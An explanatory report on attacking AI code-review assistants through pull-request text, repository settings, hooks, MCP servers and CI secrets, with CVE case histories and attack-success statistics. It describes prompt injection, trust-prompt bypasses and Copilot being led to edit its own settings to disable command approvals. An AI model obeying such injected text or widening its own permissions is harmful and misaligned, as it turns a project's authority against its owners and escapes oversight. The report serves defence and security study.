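# Attacks through the configuration, context and permissions of AI coding assistants in code review

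## What an AI code reviewer reads and what it may do

Code review is the examination of a change to a program before the project accepts it. Projects keep their code in a repository, a folder with a record of all its past versions, usually on a hosting site such as GitHub. Anyone who wants to change the code opens a pull request, which bundles the changed files with a title and a description. Other people read the change and ask for corrections, and then a maintainer, who has authority over the project, merges or rejects it. Review catches mistakes, and it is also a security control because public projects use it to decide whether to accept code from strangers.

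Many projects now give part of this work to an AI reviewer, a coding assistant set up to examine pull requests and comment on or approve them. A coding assistant consists of a language model, which takes in text and produces text, and a harness, the program around the model. The harness assembles the model's input, carries out the actions the model requests (open a file, run a command, post a comment) and enforces the rules on which actions need a person's consent. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which compares the source code of eleven such systems, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. An attacker can mislead the model with text in a pull request, or reconfigure the harness with a file in the repository, sometimes before the model has received any text.

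### One pull request, from submission to merge

Suppose a stranger wants to fix a bug in a public project. They copy the repository to their own account (the copy is called a fork), edit the code there and open a pull request. The base branch is the version of the code that the project has accepted, and the head branch is the version that the contributor controls and can keep changing during the review. The hosting site displays the differences between the two (the diff) and starts any automated jobs that the project has attached to pull requests. Maintainers comment, the contributor pushes corrections, and the jobs run again. If a maintainer merges the change, it becomes part of the base branch and of every later copy of the project. Before the merge, nobody at the project has vouched for the change, but several machines may already have downloaded the head branch and run parts of it.

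An AI reviewer can be used in three places. The simplest is the developer's machine, where a maintainer downloads the head branch, starts a coding assistant in that folder and asks for a review. The assistant then works from the contributor's copy of every file in the repository, including the assistant's configuration files. Its commands also run with the developer's privileges, as Liu, Zhao and colleagues stress in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026). The assistant can therefore reach passwords, keys and other projects on the machine unless they are isolated from it.

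The assistant can also run on a continuous integration (CI) runner, the machine that carries out a project's automated jobs. On GitHub, a file called a workflow defines the jobs and the events that start them. In the usual sequence Microsoft describes, a pull request triggers the workflow, the harness fetches the diff, title, description and comments and builds them into the model's input, and the assistant posts its findings as review comments. Some projects also let the assistant edit files, create commits or open pull requests. The runner is often a temporary virtual machine, so an attack there may not damage a developer's computer. But the runner may hold a token for the repository, cloud credentials, keys for publishing packages and the key to which model use is billed. Because nobody is at the runner to answer permission requests, the project must decide beforehand what the assistant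 may do.

A hosted review service runs on the vendor's machines. The project grants the service rights over the repository, the vendor picks the harness, and customers see little of what it loads. A rough comparison is a Claude Code cloud session, in which Anthropic's coding assistant works on a fresh copy of a repository away from the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence*, such a session uses the settings committed to the repository but not the user's personal settings, and it applies an organisation's central policies only if they come from a server. Moving a review off the user's computer can therefore remove the user's own restrictions while keeping the repository's configuration.

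### What fills the context window

The context window is all the text the model receives for one response, whoever wrote it, and the user writes very little of it. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) ran 1,886 releases of five coding assistants (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and OpenCode) with the same 21-character prompt and intercepted the first request each sent to its main model. In the latest releases, the user's prompt made up less than 0.1% of the request. Almost all the rest came from the vendor. It consisted of the system prompt, which sets out the assistant's role and working rules, further messages of instructions and facts, and the tool definitions, which describe the actions the model can request. Claude Code's latest request was 74,078 characters long, with 20 tool definitions taking up 77.4% and the system prompt 13%. Tool definitions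 took up only 18.9% of Gemini CLI's request. Total length ranged from 29,387 characters in OpenCode to 124,873 in Qwen Code.

Tool definitions carry instructions as well as technical detail. In Claude Code, the description of one tool, which coordinates several agents, is 19,290 characters long, more than all of the assistant's instruction text outside the tool definitions. Maintainers who read only the system prompt to learn what governs their AI reviewer will miss most of the material. The material also changes between releases, and 29% of the steps from one release to the next altered an instruction or a tool. Text about permissions and hard-to-reverse operations made up between 1.9% and 12.2% of the instruction text in the latest releases. When Paixão and colleagues traced changes in the four open-source assistants to their documented reasons, safety or security appeared in 13 of the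 444 cases that gave a reason. These figures measure only quantity, and a short rule can still be effective.

The captures came from an empty folder before any tool had run, so they show only the vendor's layer, without anything a repository adds. In an actual review, the context also includes outside text. Instruction files load at the start. The contributor wrote the title, the description and the changed files, and on a public project other people can usually add comments. A human reviewer sees these as a formatted page, while the model receives the raw text, including parts that a browser does not display. The model then calls tools to get more material, such as neighbouring files, test output, a linked bug report or a web page. Each result enters the context window as a tool result, but its author is whoever wrote the content that the harness fetched. Test output is easy to misjudge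 because it looks like the machine's own report, although the contributor's code may have printed it.

Model providers attach a role to each message, such as "system", "user" or "assistant", but the role does not establish who wrote the text. Paixão and colleagues found that Gemini CLI and Qwen Code place some of the vendor's text in messages with the user's role, and that both sometimes insert a ready-made reply, not written by the model, under the model's role. The role shows only where the harness put the text, and a harness could as easily put a stranger's pull-request description in a message with the user's role.

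This mixture makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input so that the model follows the text's author instead of its user. Liu and colleagues describe how it works in a coding assistant. A developer gives the assistant an ordinary task, and the assistant reads project material that includes a neutrally worded sentence presenting an extra action as a routine project requirement. Because instructions and data reach the model in one stream, it may treat the sentence as part of the task, and the harness then carries out whatever the model requests. A plain chatbot could only produce bad text, which the user could reject, but a coding assistant can run commands, change files and contact other machines.

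Hostile text can also come from outside the repository. Liu and colleagues list as sources the rules and skills that developers download from one another (a skill is a packaged set of instructions for a particular kind of task), and connected services such as message channels, databases and web pages. They note that publishing a skill takes a text file and a week-old GitHub account, with no security review.

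### Instruction files and settings files

Repositories hold two kinds of file for coding assistants: instruction files, which contain plain language that the model interprets, and settings files, which contain machine-readable values that the harness applies. They are easy to confuse because they often sit in the same folder.

The best-known instruction files are CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, AGENTS.md for several other assistants, Cursor's rules files and GitHub Copilot's copilot-instructions.md. They typically record build commands, naming conventions and project layout. Anthropic, in *How Claude remembers your project*, describes this material as context, "not enforced configuration": the model usually follows it, but less well as the file grows, and may pick arbitrarily between conflicting rules. Claude Code combines the organisation's, user's and project's files without letting one replace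 another.

Claude Code loads an instruction file in a subfolder only when the model reads something in that subfolder, and an instruction file can import others, up to four steps deep. A maintainer who checks the list of loaded files at the start of a review may therefore miss files that load later. The first time a project's instruction file imports something from outside the working folder, Claude Code asks the user to approve it. Anthropic's stated reason is that other people may have committed the instruction file.

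The harness applies settings files directly, without the model interpreting them. The main settings file for a Claude Code project is .claude/settings.json, and a separate file, .mcp.json, lists the project's external tools. A University of Maryland course page lists further folders that Claude Code reads, for agents, skills, commands and hooks. A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session or just before the model uses a tool. Teams use hooks to run checks and block forbidden actions. But anyone who can write a hook into a settings file that the harness accepts can run a command on that machine, and the model does not decide whether it runs. An MCP server, an external tool connected through the Model Context Protocol, poses a similar risk because a settings file often contains the command that starts it. The server also supplies tool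 definitions, so its author gets text into the context window as well.

Settings files also hold the tool allowlist, the list of actions that the assistant may take without further permission. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a deny rule overrides an allow rule. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* states that the harness enforces these rules and that instructions in a prompt or a CLAUDE.md file cannot change them. A misled model can therefore request an action but cannot override the rules. By default, Claude Code reads files in the working folder without asking and asks before it runs most commands, so hostile text can reach the model without approval, and the control applies only when the model tries to act. How much this protects the user depends on the allowlist, because Claude Code doesn't ask about a command that the list already covers. A sandbox,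 an isolated environment that limits which files, secrets and network addresses a process can reach, is a separate layer. In Claude Code it covers shell commands and the processes they start but not the other tools.

When settings conflict, Anthropic gives priority to the organisation's managed settings, followed by command-line options, the user's private file for the project, the project's shared file, and the user's general file. The shared file, which anyone can propose changing in a pull request, therefore overrides a developer's general preferences. Lists of permitted actions merge, so the shared file can add entries to the developer's own list, although it cannot cancel a prohibition.

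Claude Code ignores certain values in a repository's files, including the mode that skips every permission question. Others take effect only after the user approves a trust prompt, which a harness shows before accepting a folder's contents and settings. Claude Code saves the answer in the user's home directory, where a pull request cannot change it. But the answer applies to the project rather than to a particular version of its files, so a maintainer who trusted the folder last year may see no new prompt after switching it to a stranger's head branch.

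Most of these examples come from Claude Code because Anthropic documents it in detail, but the design is widespread. Of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined, nine support skills and eight support MCP servers. Codex has adopted Claude Code's vocabulary for hooks verbatim. The same study also found that rules of behaviour are moving from the prompt into configuration, which makes the rules firmer and makes control of the settings file more useful to an attacker.

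### How a CI job gets its secrets

A CI job often needs secrets, such as a password for a private package store or a token that lets it write to the repository. GitHub decides whether to provide them largely based on the event that started the job, for reasons it explains in *Securely using pull_request_target*. The ordinary event for a proposed change, pull_request, runs the workflow file from that change. If the change comes from a fork, the contributor may have rewritten the job, so GitHub gives the job a read-only token and withholds the other secrets.

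For the pull_request_target event, GitHub instead takes the workflow from the project's default branch (normally the main line of accepted code), where the contributor cannot edit it. It also gives the job the project's secrets and a token that usually has write access. The job starts without manual approval whenever somebody opens or reopens a pull request or updates its head branch (The Hacker News, 2026). This is reasonable for adding a label or a status message, because only the project's own code runs.

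The trusted workflow becomes dangerous when it downloads the head branch and then runs something from it. Downloading alone executes nothing, but the next step might be the project's usual test command, which follows build scripts, dependencies and configuration files that the contributor has just supplied. Their contents then run with access to the project's secrets. Security people call this a "pwn request", and it doesn't require AI. Fiedler and Larson (2026), in *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization*, connect it to malicious releases of the Python packages Ultralytics in December 2024 and LiteLLM and Telnyx in March 2026, the last two through a compromised security scanner.

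AI reviewers push projects towards the risky event because they normally need a secret to call a model and permission to post comments, and a pull_request job for a fork has neither. Once a job has both, a contributor can attack it in two ways. If the harness starts inside the downloaded head branch and accepts the settings files there, a hook or an MCP server can run a command, much as a build script would. The contributor can also use prompt injection, which doesn't require the job to run any of their files. GitHub advises that a privileged job should inspect a contributor's files as data and never run them. This is sound advice for ordinary programs, but an AI reviewer that only reads the diff can still be made to take actions by text in it.

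GitHub has tightened the defaults in stages:

- Since a change that GitHub announced in *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), the privileged workflow always comes from the default branch, so that an old and vulnerable copy on another branch can no longer run.
- In June 2026 GitHub (2026) made its standard download step refuse a fork's pull-request code in jobs of this kind. Other means of fetching the code remain open, and so do other events, including the one that fires when somebody writes a comment, which is a common way to summon an AI reviewer.
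- GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) set that date for blocking the event in public repositories unless a policy allows it. Private and internal repositories keep the old behaviour.

A project whose AI reviewer depends on the event can write an exception for itself, and it is hard to see how some projects would avoid doing so.

### Who can write what

Three types of attacker recur in the literature on these systems. An outside contributor has an account on the hosting site but no rights over the project. The author of a shared rules file or plugin (a plugin packages configuration such as hooks for use in many projects) may never contribute to the project directly, and relies on one of its developers to install the package. A compromised colleague is someone with write access who has turned against the project or whose account somebody else controls. This attacker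 is in a strong position because GitHub lets every user with write access trigger workflows by default (GitHub, 2026). The table assumes a public repository on GitHub without extra restrictions.

| Attacker | Instruction files | Settings files | Pull-request text and changed files | CI jobs and secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside contributor | Any, but only on the head branch until a maintainer merges it | Any, but only on the head branch; they matter early if a harness starts in that folder | All of the contributor's own pull request, and comments on other people's | Can rewrite the workflow for a job without secrets; can supply text and files to a privileged job, but not its workflow |
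| Author of a shared rules file or plugin | The imported text, in every project that imports it, and later versions if the project updates | Hooks and other configuration inside a plugin, once a developer installs it | None directly; a misled assistant may write them | None directly, unless the job loads the shared file or plugin |
| Compromised colleague | Any branch the account can push to, including the base branch if no rule demands review | The same, and from the base branch they reach every teammate's copy | All of the account's own, plus changes to branches inside the repository | Can change workflows on branches within reach and start jobs that receive secrets |

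## How this differs from an ordinary software vulnerability

Developers usually fix a security flaw in a program by correcting the faulty code and releasing a new version. Some attacks on AI reviewers can be fixed this way, but others can't, because the reviewer is working as designed when it reads text and acts on it. Security engineers often compare these attacks to SQL injection, a flaw that affected websites for years and now has a reliable fix.

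### SQL injection and its cure

Programs query databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website has a search box, and a poorly written program builds each query by pasting the visitor's words into a line of SQL. The database's parser, which works out the structure of a query, receives only the finished line. If the visitor types punctuation that closes the search term early, the parser treats the remaining words as SQL, and the database runs a command the visitor wrote.

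A parameterised query prevents this. The program first sends the query with an empty slot for the search term, and the database fixes the query's structure. The visitor's words go into the slot only after that, so the database can only treat them as a value, whatever they contain. The programmer never has to guess which inputs are hostile.

Prompt injection resembles the careless search box, because the project's instructions and a stranger's pull request reach the model as one sequence of text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) places prompt injection in a family of flaws in which one channel carries both commands and data. The family includes buffer overflows, where oversized input spills into memory that controls the program, and cross-site scripting, where one visitor's text runs as code in another's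 browser. Engineers contained the older flaws by changing how systems were structured, for example by making data areas of memory non-executable, rather than by getting better at spotting hostile input. In the paper's list of fixes, the entry for prompt injection is "open".

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is misleading. In its post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that a database handles instructions and data differently, so a parameterised query enforces a distinction that already exists. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train it to give some text priority, and a harness can mark the contributor's text as data. Both make attacks harder, but neither gives the model a built-in separation between instructions and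 data. The post concludes that there may never be a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

Narisetty and colleagues explain the same difficulty in terms of grammar. A parser can separate code from data in SQL because SQL has fixed rules for both, but English has no such rules. A code comment that asks people to run the tests before merging is an instruction to a maintainer but only information to someone studying the code. Its wording does not determine which it is for an AI reviewer.

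*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), which deals with assistants that query databases, treats prompt injection as a data-flow problem and proposes keeping unsanitised data out of the prompt. This would keep hostile text away from the model, but it is hard to see how an AI reviewer could follow the rule, since it has to examine text written by strangers. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) demonstrates that untrusted data can also pass as trusted data, so even perfectly separating instructions from data would not stop every attack.

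### The confused deputy

The NCSC post recommends a different comparison, with the confused deputy, which is a program that has authority and is induced to use it by someone who doesn't. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also stored usage statistics in a system folder, so the operators gave it permission to write there. The same folder held the company's billing records. When one customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the records.

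Hardy finds no faulty line of code to blame. The instructions for writing debugging output were correct until the operators added the permission. Checking for the billing file's name would not have been enough, because the folder held other sensitive files. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the operators, and no way to specify which one to use for a particular file.

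An AI reviewer that holds a project's token can go wrong in the same way:

1. The project gives the review job a token that can comment on pull requests and change files in the repository.
2. A stranger with no rights over the project opens a pull request, whose description presents some extra action as a normal part of the review.
3. The harness places the description in the context window, next to the project's own instructions.
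4. The model treats the extra action as part of its task and requests it.
5. The harness compares the request with the tool allowlist. The project has permitted actions of this type, so the harness carries it out with the project's token.
6. GitHub finds the token valid and records the action under the reviewer's account.

Every access check in this sequence works correctly. The stranger has used the project's authority without stealing the token or even seeing it. Hardy's point about added permissions also applies here. A reviewer that is fairly harmless while it can only post comments becomes dangerous once it can also change files, even if its code and prompt stay the same.

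Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. The customer would have given the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have had no capability for it to give. This solution only partly works for AI reviewers. The compiler's programmer knew which authority each line of code should use and lacked only a way to specify it. With an AI agent, according to *Silent Egress* (2026), the uncertainty is about what the principal (the party the agent acts for) intended. A model that mistakes the stranger's sentence for part of the project's request could use the project's capability to carry it out.

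For this reason David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a confused model can do. The post quotes a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An AI reviewer reading a stranger's pull request would then have only that stranger's privileges. The Agents Rule of Two, which limits the powers an assistant may combine in one session, has a similar aim.

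### The case for treating these as ordinary flaws

Much of the published research suggests that little about these attacks is new. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used coding assistants and found 15 security issues, which they attribute mainly to inadequate policies, such as file tools that work outside the project's folder, and to implementation mistakes. By combining the issues, they ran arbitrary commands in five assistants and extracted data from across the machine in four, without the user's approval. They describe a malicious project folder as a well-known threat to ordinary code editors, since opening one can trigger whatever its author embedded in it. Attacks on CI runners have an even clearer precedent in the "pwn request". The fix is to stop running untrusted files with privileges, whether or not a language model is involved.

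The argument also applies to prompt injection, which *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) describes as an evolution of classical injection and confused-deputy attacks, because in each of them a system treats data as instructions. Narisetty and colleagues trace the proposed defences to the principle of least privilege and to the reference monitor, a small component that checks every action against a policy, and date the basic structure to the 1970s. On this view, a language model is one more component that handles hostile input. Giving it both a stranger's text and a token with write access is a design error that engineers have long known how to correct, and the correction does not require making the model harder to fool.

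This argument is persuasive for a large share of the reported attacks, and the NCSC itself favours fixed limits on what the system can do. It is weakest where the harmful action is also the reviewer's job. A reviewer with no bugs, no secrets and no ability to run commands can still approve a bad change because it contains a misleading passage, and a permission rule cannot distinguish that approval from a deserved one. The project can remove the reviewer's permission to approve changes, but it then loses part of the reason for having the reviewer.

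### Deterministic and model-mediated flaws

How much the familiar remedies help depends on whether the attack has to pass through the model. In a deterministic flaw, the harness applies a settings file before the model acts, and the same file has the same effect every time. Liu and colleagues give an example from Claude Code (CVE-2025-65099), in which a project's configuration file could run code before the developer saw the trust prompt. In a model-mediated flaw, the attacker's text has to change what the model requests, so the attack succeeds only some of the time.

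Some attacks combine the two. In GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-62222), text hidden in source files could lead the assistant to edit a settings file so that terminal commands no longer needed approval. The model would not necessarily make the edit, but once it did, the harness always applied the new setting. A vendor can block this route by denying the assistant write access to its own settings, even if the model remains just as easy to mislead.

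| | Deterministic flaw | Model-mediated flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A missing or late check in the harness, or a setting that should have had no effect | Instructions and outside text reach the model as one sequence |
| Reproducibility | Same file and version, same result | The same text may work once and fail the next time |
| Patching | A code change closes the hole for everyone who updates | Training, prompts and filters lower the probability; removing a permission rules out one action |
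| Detection by scanners | A program can parse the file and list the commands and permissions in it | A program must judge the meaning of ordinary language |
| Severity scoring | Largely a property of the product | Depends on each project's permissions and on the chance of success |
| Responsibility for the fix | The harness vendor, then users who must update | Split between model developer, harness vendor and project |

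A reported injection can be hard to reproduce. If a maintainer tries it once and nothing happens, that is only weak evidence against the report. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that models in real use do not give the same output each time, even for the same input. Vendors also change the model and the text around it between releases, so an attack can stop working without a deliberate fix and may start working again later.

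The model's part of the problem has no patch in the usual sense. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) calls the weakness inherent in the architecture, because the model's usefulness depends on its ability to follow natural-language instructions. It adds that attackers can study any published defence and look for ways around it.

Language causes the same problem for scanners. An attacker can rephrase a sentence in endless ways, which is why David C is wary of filters that block known bad phrases. Narisetty and colleagues cite a detector that scored perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of the injections in another collection. However, attackers don't always rely on wording alone. Liu and colleagues report that when the security company Snyk scanned shared skills, 91% of the confirmed malicious ones combined prompt injection with conventional malware, which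 ordinary scanners have some chance of finding.

Severity scores fit model-mediated flaws poorly. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the usual scale from 0 to 10, considers how an attacker reaches a flaw, what conditions the attack needs and how much harm follows. It can record that an attack may need several tries, but not that each has a 3% chance of success. The harm also varies between users of the same product, so a single score will be wrong for many of the projects that use it. David C puts the worst case at whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools, which is very little for a reviewer that can only read and a great deal for one that can publish packages.

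This also makes it hard to say who should fix the problem. The vendor should fix a trust prompt that appears too late, and a project that wrote its own unsafe workflow has to repair it. For a model-mediated flaw, Liu and colleagues want vendors to build clearer trust boundaries and safer defaults, and developers to isolate sensitive files and watch what the assistant does. David C assigns the remaining risk to the people who build and own the system, and says a language model may be the wrong tool if the system's security cannot tolerate that risk. No single party can declare the problem fixed, and each can reasonably point to something another should have done.

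### Repeated attempts

A model-mediated attack can fail on one try and succeed on a later one, so its chance of success on a single try, p, may be a poor guide to the danger. If n attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the others, they all fail with probability (1-p)^n. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore 1-(1-p)^n. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for repeated attempts at a single problem.

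Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. The attacker's chance of at least one success is 9.6% after 10 attempts, 63.4% after 100 and 95.1% after 300. It passes 50% at the 69th attempt. If a defence cuts the chance per attempt to 0.1%, the attacker needs 693 attempts to pass 50%. That is a real gain, though perhaps not enough against an attacker who has automated the attempts. In code review, a new attempt can require only another push to the head branch, if the project has set its reviewer to run again on each update.

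The formula also shows how much testing a fix needs. If p were still 1% after the fix, 20 test runs would include no successful attack 82% of the time, and the fix would wrongly appear to work. It takes 299 runs to bring the chance of this error below 5%.

All of this assumes that attempts are independent, an assumption that fails in several ways. For example, if a model always gives the same reply to the same text, submitting that text a hundred times amounts to one attempt, so *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) limits the calculation to attempts that are "genuinely different". Random variation in the replies helps the attacker. In a test on a small open model, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that attempts were close to independent, but resending a single prompt still lowered the estimated chance of success over ten attempts from more than 99% to 93.6%.

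Targets also differ, so the formula overestimates success over repeated attempts when p is an average. If p is 2% for half of all projects and zero for the rest, the average is 1%. After 100 attempts on each project, the formula with this average predicts success against 63% of them. The true figure is 43%, and it can never exceed 50%. Real measurements show the same pattern. For Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, Narisetty and colleagues quote success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. With p at 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is close, but 99% for a hundred, which is far too high.

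Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 contains an even clearer case of uneven results. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios against an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, and 2.68% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, each scenario would have had a 99.6% probability of at least one successful attack, but in 13 of the 40 no attempt succeeded. The set-up may explain part of this unevenness, because safety filters had passed 57% of the answered requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8.

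When some targets are easier to attack than others, the ranking of two attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Feng and colleagues compared two ways of getting a model to answer forbidden questions, and the one that succeeded less often on a single attempt was ahead by the fifteenth. A test that allows only one attempt can therefore make the more dangerous attack look weaker.

Attackers also learn from their failures, which raises p over time and makes the formula's result too low. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports on a contest in which teams tried to get injected text past several defences. Teams that eventually beat one type of detector made an average of 89 submissions before their first success, with a spread of 426. If every submission had had the same independent chance of success, the spread would have been about as large as the average. Learning and differences in skill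 probably each explain part of the excess.

Defenders can react too. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection, and David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine the text before it works. On a public project, the attempts are also visible as pull requests, and a maintainer who recognises one can block the account, but the attacker can still use the refined text on another project.

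## Vulnerability reports: settings files that run commands or widen permissions

Attacks through settings files mostly bypass the model, which makes them easy to demonstrate. Researchers often had a settings file open the calculator on their own machine, because a file that can do that can run any other command. Vendors fixed many of these flaws with ordinary code changes, and most of the fixed ones have a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Vendors and researchers mostly agree that a repository's settings should do nothing until the user trusts the folder, but they disagree about what the settings may do afterwards.

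### Three flaws in Claude Code

The security company Check Point found three ways to attack a developer through the settings that a repository supplies to Claude Code. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) described them on 25 February 2026, after Anthropic had fixed all three. The attacker only had to control the settings files in a repository that the victim would open. To do so, the attacker could add the files in a pull request alongside genuine changes, publish a project that looked useful, or take over an account inside a company. Donenfeld and Vanunu note that reviewers tend to regard such files as metadata and read them less closely than code.

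The first flaw involved hooks. The researchers wrote a hook that ran at the start of a session, then opened the folder in Claude Code. The trust prompt warned that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". They expected a second prompt before the hook ran, like the one that appears when the model tries to run a shell command. Instead, the hook ran as soon as they accepted the trust prompt, which had not made clear that accepting would allow this. Anthropic fixed the flaw by making the warning more explicit.

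Claude Code now warned users that commands in .mcp.json might run, so the researchers looked for a way to avoid the prompt. Claude Code has two settings that approve a project's MCP servers automatically, which saves teammates from approving each one by hand. An attacker could put both in the repository's own settings file and in effect give the approval for the user. When the researchers used them, Claude Code started the server and the calculator opened before anyone could answer the trust prompt. Since the fix, Claude Code waits for the user's approval before it starts a server, even if the repository contains these settings.

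The third flaw exposed the user's API key, the credential that identifies a customer and authorises billing, rather than running a command. A settings file can set environment variables, which are named values that a program reads while it runs. One of these held the web address to which Claude Code sends its requests, and a repository could replace it with an attacker's address. Claude Code then sent several requests, each containing the key, before the user had answered the trust prompt. With a stolen key, an attacker could run up charges and read, change or delete files that the victim's colleagues kept in the same shared workspace on Anthropic's platform.

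Accounts of the third fix differ. Donenfeld and Vanunu write that Claude Code now sends no requests until the user accepts the trust prompt. *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report by the security company Adversa AI, states that Anthropic blocked the setting in project files. If the fix only delayed requests, the key would be unprotected once a user accepted the prompt in a hostile repository. The table combines Check Point's dates with version numbers from Adversa AI and severity scores from TechRadar's *Security experts flag multiple issues in Claude Code*.

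| | Hooks | MCP consent | Redirected service address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to Anthropic | 21 July 2025 | 3 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Fix | 26 August 2025 | 22 September 2025, version 1.0.111 | 28 December 2025, version 2.0.65 |
| Public notice | 29 August 2025, advisory without a CVE number | 3 October 2025, CVE-2025-59536 | 21 January 2026, CVE-2026-21852 |
| Severity (0 to 10) | None given | 8.7 | 5.3 |

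In the second and third cases, the harness acted on the repository's settings before the user had answered. The same mistake occurred again in 2026. *The Repo Shouldn't Get to Vote on Its Own Trust* (Crosley, 2026) describes two more ways around Claude Code's trust prompt. Anthropic disclosed them on 18 March and 24 April, both with a severity of 7.7. In the March case, Claude Code read the project's settings file before it checked for trust, and a permission mode set in that file was enough to pass the check. Adversa AI lists what appears to be the same flaw as CVE-2026-33068, fixed in version 2.1.53.

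Adversa AI complains that Anthropic patched each setting separately and never reviewed the general rule that a repository may configure the harness. The series of similar flaws partly supports this complaint. A review of Claude Code's own settings would still have missed one route of attack, the settings of other programs that the harness starts. For example, Heaton (2026) reports in *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* that Git settings inside a folder received from someone else could run commands in seven coding assistants, in some of them before the trust prompt.

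### The same settings on a CI runner

On a CI runner, the harness or the project has to decide beforehand what to trust. Before version 1.0.74, Anthropic's Claude Code Action, which runs Claude Code in GitHub workflows, trusted the contributor. According to *CVE-2026-47751 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the action downloaded the head branch of a pull request, read .mcp.json from it and enabled every MCP server listed there.

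The attacker had to open a pull request containing a malicious .mcp.json file. The action then had to run on that pull request, either automatically or because someone with the necessary rights triggered it, for example with a comment. When the action ran, the attacker's command executed on the runner with access to the secrets available to the workflow. A maintainer who requested an AI review because they distrusted the change would have set off the attack.

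The fixed action restores the .claude folder and .mcp.json from the base branch before Claude Code starts. NVD lists 1.0.74 as the first fixed version, while *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution*, the advisory from Tenable, which found the flaw, lists 1.0.78. A project that requires 1.0.78 or later has the fix whichever source is right.

Tenable's timeline also shows that the problem was hard to classify. Tenable reported it on 12 February 2026. The next day, an automated triage step dismissed it as a configuration issue, Tenable objected, and Anthropic reopened the report with low severity. Anthropic raised the severity to medium on 22 February and confirmed on 24 March that it had released a fix. NVD published its entry on 16 July, so projects relying on it for warnings would have learned of the flaw about sixteen weeks after Anthropic confirmed the fix.

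GitHub gave the flaw a severity score of 5.3, or "medium", which is surprisingly low for one that lets a stranger run commands. The detailed score rates the direct effect on the vulnerable system as low but the effect on other systems as high, because a runner may hold nothing valuable itself but have credentials for systems that do. "Medium" probably understates the risk for a project whose runner can publish packages.

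Adversa AI demonstrated the same route in its own test repository and, in May 2026, described it as open. That is hard to reconcile with a fix in March, unless the test used an older version of the action or a set-up that the fix did not cover. Whichever account is right, Adversa AI's advice holds that projects should not run Claude Code unattended on strangers' pull requests, and should keep production secrets away from any runner that does.

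### Assistants that edit their own settings

The attacker wrote the settings file in the cases above, but in the GitHub Copilot case described earlier, the attacker needed only text that led the assistant to make the change. *GitHub Copilot*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, explains how this worked in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, in the summer of 2025. Copilot could create and change files in the project folder without the user's approval, and it saved its edits to disk immediately. It could therefore edit one of the project's settings files to turn on an option that disabled all confirmations. The option was experimental but present in the normal version of the editor.

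Each of these choices had a purpose, but together they let an assistant with permission only to edit files give itself permission to run commands. Text in anything Copilot read could therefore lead it to change the setting and then run a command on the developer's machine. The blog's author also tried instructions written in invisible characters. These worked several times but were less reliable, and models often refused them.

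The author reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft replied some weeks later that it was already tracking the issue, and fixed it in its August updates. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and Ari Marzouk had also found it independently, which suggests it was not especially hard to find.

Liu and colleagues call this flaw CVE-2025-62222, while Embrace The Red calls it CVE-2025-53773. The second number is almost certainly right. Its entry in GCVE, a public vulnerability database, links to the Embrace The Red post. According to GCVE (2025), CVE-2025-62222 was reserved on 8 October 2025 and published on 11 November, well after the August fix. It belongs to a separate flaw in the Copilot Chat extension.

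Marzouk reported getting around the August fix in a post dated 27 November 2025, which appears in Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*, a page that collects public posts about the flaw. Microsoft had by then released another patch, under CVE-2025-64660.

Such fixes are difficult partly because a project folder contains many files that can cause a command to run. Embrace The Red mentions the editor's task definitions, its list of MCP servers and the settings of other coding assistants. Developers often use more than one assistant in the same folder, so a misled assistant could change the settings of another. A vendor that protects only its own product's files does not prevent this. Embrace The Red would prefer a person to approve every file change, which would block all these attacks but make an assistant that edits code much less convenient. A compromise is to ask for approval only for changes to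 settings files, which Claude Code had adopted by October 2026, according to Anthropic's release notes.
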